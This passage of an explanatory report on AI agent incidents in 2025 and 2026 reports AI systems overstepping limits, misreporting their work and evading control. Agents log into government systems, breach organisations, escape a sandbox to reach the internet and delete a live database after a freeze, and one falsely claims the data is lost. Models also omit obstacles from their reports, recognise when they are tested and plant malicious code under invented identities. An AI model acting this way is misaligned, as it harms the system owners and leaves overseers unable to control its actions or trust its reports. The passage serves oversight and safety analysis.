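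An OpenAI agent was researching government spending on healthcare. On 18 June, after running into obstacles, it logged into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and then got into three more government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*. The Medicare service holds aggregate statistics, while separate systems store individual claims. OpenAI told the Australian government almost three months after the incident.

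According to Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*, an Albanian report, OpenAI says it began investigating as soon as it learned of the incident but accepts that it should have shared its first findings sooner. It has apologised and promised to pay for security measures at the affected agencies. The delay resembles the Cruise case, since the company that held the evidence also stood to lose from it. Agencies that don't know an agent has been in their systems can't change passwords or check what else it accessed.

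Anthropic's agents have done similar things. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it was still tightening its rules and had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

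### A shutdown that took too long

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts about its own systems. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the flagged process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got past its network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, it should have ended about two hours earlier.

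Detection time had fallen from days to minutes since July, and stopping the agent now took longer than detecting the problem. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each research project to have its own off-switch.

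A faster switch would help a lot if the two and a half hours were spent finding out how to stop the run, but little if they were spent deciding whether to stop it. The 30-minute rule helps with a slow decision only if software enforces it, stopping the run unless someone has cleared the alert.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was meant to handle more complex work with less human help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

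OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, not a lack of ability. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest when reporting its work and the actions it had taken.

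The model was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", and users would have liked that improvement. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits. The two goals conflict because a permission limit is itself an obstacle. An agent trained to keep trying when a test fails may also keep trying when a login page blocks it, unless it is trained to tell the difference.

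OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is an example of a promotion gate stopping a more capable system because it handled its authority badly. OpenAI had a launch date and an audience, so the decision was presumably a setback, though a smaller one than abandoning the model would have been. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

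The standard was mostly a comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders also had reason to doubt. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. However, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the model carried out an unrequested attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of simulation runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for these runs, so the figures don't describe the product customers use. They do show that a newer model can do better on its developer's measure of staying within scope but much worse on an outside one.

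OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling 6.1. In the published test results, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues, and it seems right, that a level score on tests that models increasingly recognise means the developer is losing ground.

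A gate that compares each model only with the last one can also become looser over time. Suppose each release may break its limits 5% more often than its predecessor and still count as "similar". After ten releases, violations could be 63% more common without any release failing the gate. A fixed maximum rate would prevent this, but OpenAI hasn't published one for scope violations.

The incomplete reports matter to anyone who deploys such a model. If the shop's agent runs on GPT-6.2 Astra and omits from its summary that it couldn't run two of the tests, an engineer who reads only the summary will approve the change and record it as a clean case.

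### A deleted database at an ordinary company

Most companies that lose data to an agent have a simpler problem than OpenAI's. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he tried a rollback and recovered it.

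On the shop's ladder, the agent was at level 5. It could change the live database without asking, and the freeze existed only as a sentence in its instructions. Lemkin believed he had demoted the agent to reading and suggesting, but its permissions hadn't changed. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The same mistake would then destroy only test data.

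The case also shows why someone should test a rollback before needing it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that was still recoverable.

### How the limits failed

An agent can do more than its developer intended because nobody set a limit, someone configured the limit wrongly, the limit was written down but not enforced, or the agent got past the enforcement. One incident can involve more than one of these failures.

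| Incident | Limit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Possibly no limit on logging into outside systems |
| Anthropic's tests | Boundaries of the test | Misconfigured |
| 20 September, escape | No internet access | Misconfigured |
| 20 September, shutdown | Stop within 30 minutes unless cleared | Written but apparently not enforced |
| Replit | "Make no changes" | Written but not enforced |
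| Speedrun, instruction | Post only to Slack | Written but not enforced |
| Speedrun, sandbox | No outside access | Enforced and failed |
| Hugging Face | Isolation of the test | Enforced and failed |

The Medicare case is the hardest to classify. The agent needed internet access for its research, and OpenAI either had no limit to keep it out of systems that require a login or had one that failed. It is also hard to distinguish a misconfigured limit from one that failed, because any hole in a sandbox looks like a configuration error once someone has found it. A useful test is whether the limit would have held if set up as its designers intended.

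The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Developers should replace an instruction with a permission that the agent can't change, as GitHub does by giving its agents read-only access. An operator can find many missing or misconfigured limits by testing them. At the shop, an engineer could log in with the agent's account and try to merge into the payment code, delete a customer record and email a stranger. If any attempt succeeds, she has found a missing or misconfigured limit in a morning, without harming customers.

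That check won't find a weakness that only a very persistent agent would discover. For such agents, the operator needs a second limit behind the first and a quick way to notice when the first has failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) draws this conclusion from the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, places several barriers around them and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which addresses the weakness in the old sandbox's record, since a barrier that held against earlier models still needs testing against newer ones.

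For most operators, the simpler failures are probably more pressing. The shop's agent could easily have write access to something it was only told not to touch, but it is unlikely to spend an hour trying to escape a sandbox.

### What incident lists leave out

The table can't show how often limits work, because people rarely report the cases where a limit holds. An action blocked by automated review, for example, may only be logged, while one that gets through may become a news story. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because the public heard about a gate that worked.

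Incident lists also omit the total number of runs, so readers can't tell whether five breaches occurred in a thousand runs, which would be alarming, or in ten million, which would be a remarkably good record. One exception is AISI's cybersecurity trials, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, according to UA.News. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

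That is a rate of about 8%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%. It isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because the agents had been asked to hack, and AISI found that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set up, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way to finish them. An agent that updates libraries has much less reason to go outside its boundaries.

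Companies also find more incidents when they look harder. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past behaviour and has warned that it may uncover more cases. A developer that keeps no logs, by contrast, will appear to have a clean record. Comparing developers by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise those that check more thoroughly. A regulator could reduce this problem by also asking each company how many runs it examined.

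thezvi proposes that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would supply much of the missing evidence. If a sandbox blocked 400 serious attempts and let two through, outsiders would know that it usually works and also that the agents often try. At present they usually learn only about the two.

### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a gate at an earlier stage, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because it doubts anyone can yet make a safety case as rigorous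 for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

A gate during training makes sense after 2026, since both the Hugging Face intrusion and the escape on 20 September happened before the agents involved had reached any customer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would have developers:

- check the training tasks for rewards that a model can earn by cheating
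- measure whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further training
- attack the sandbox using versions of the model from the run itself
- store the agents' logs where nobody can alter them
- page someone when a serious alert arrives, and pause the run automatically before it causes harm.

The automatic pause would have addressed the slow shutdown on 20 September. Testing the sandbox against attacks by the model it has to contain is also clearly better than relying on weaker models' clean record.

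The list is still mostly a set of good practices, whereas a safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could follow every item and still not know how often its agents would escape. thezvi similarly complains that the full list would be valuable but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve, so any of them could refuse, but all three work for the company that wants the model. In California, by contrast, the manufacturer writes the safety case and the state decides whether to accept it.

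The September guidelines covered only training. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Models therefore gain autonomy in three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model. Once employees or customers use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so it matters more that the model stays within limits without being forced to. The evidence that it will do so comes largely from tests, which models such as GPT-6.2 Astra are getting better at recognising.

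By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set capability threshold, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.

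OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but also on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' values, but they come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.
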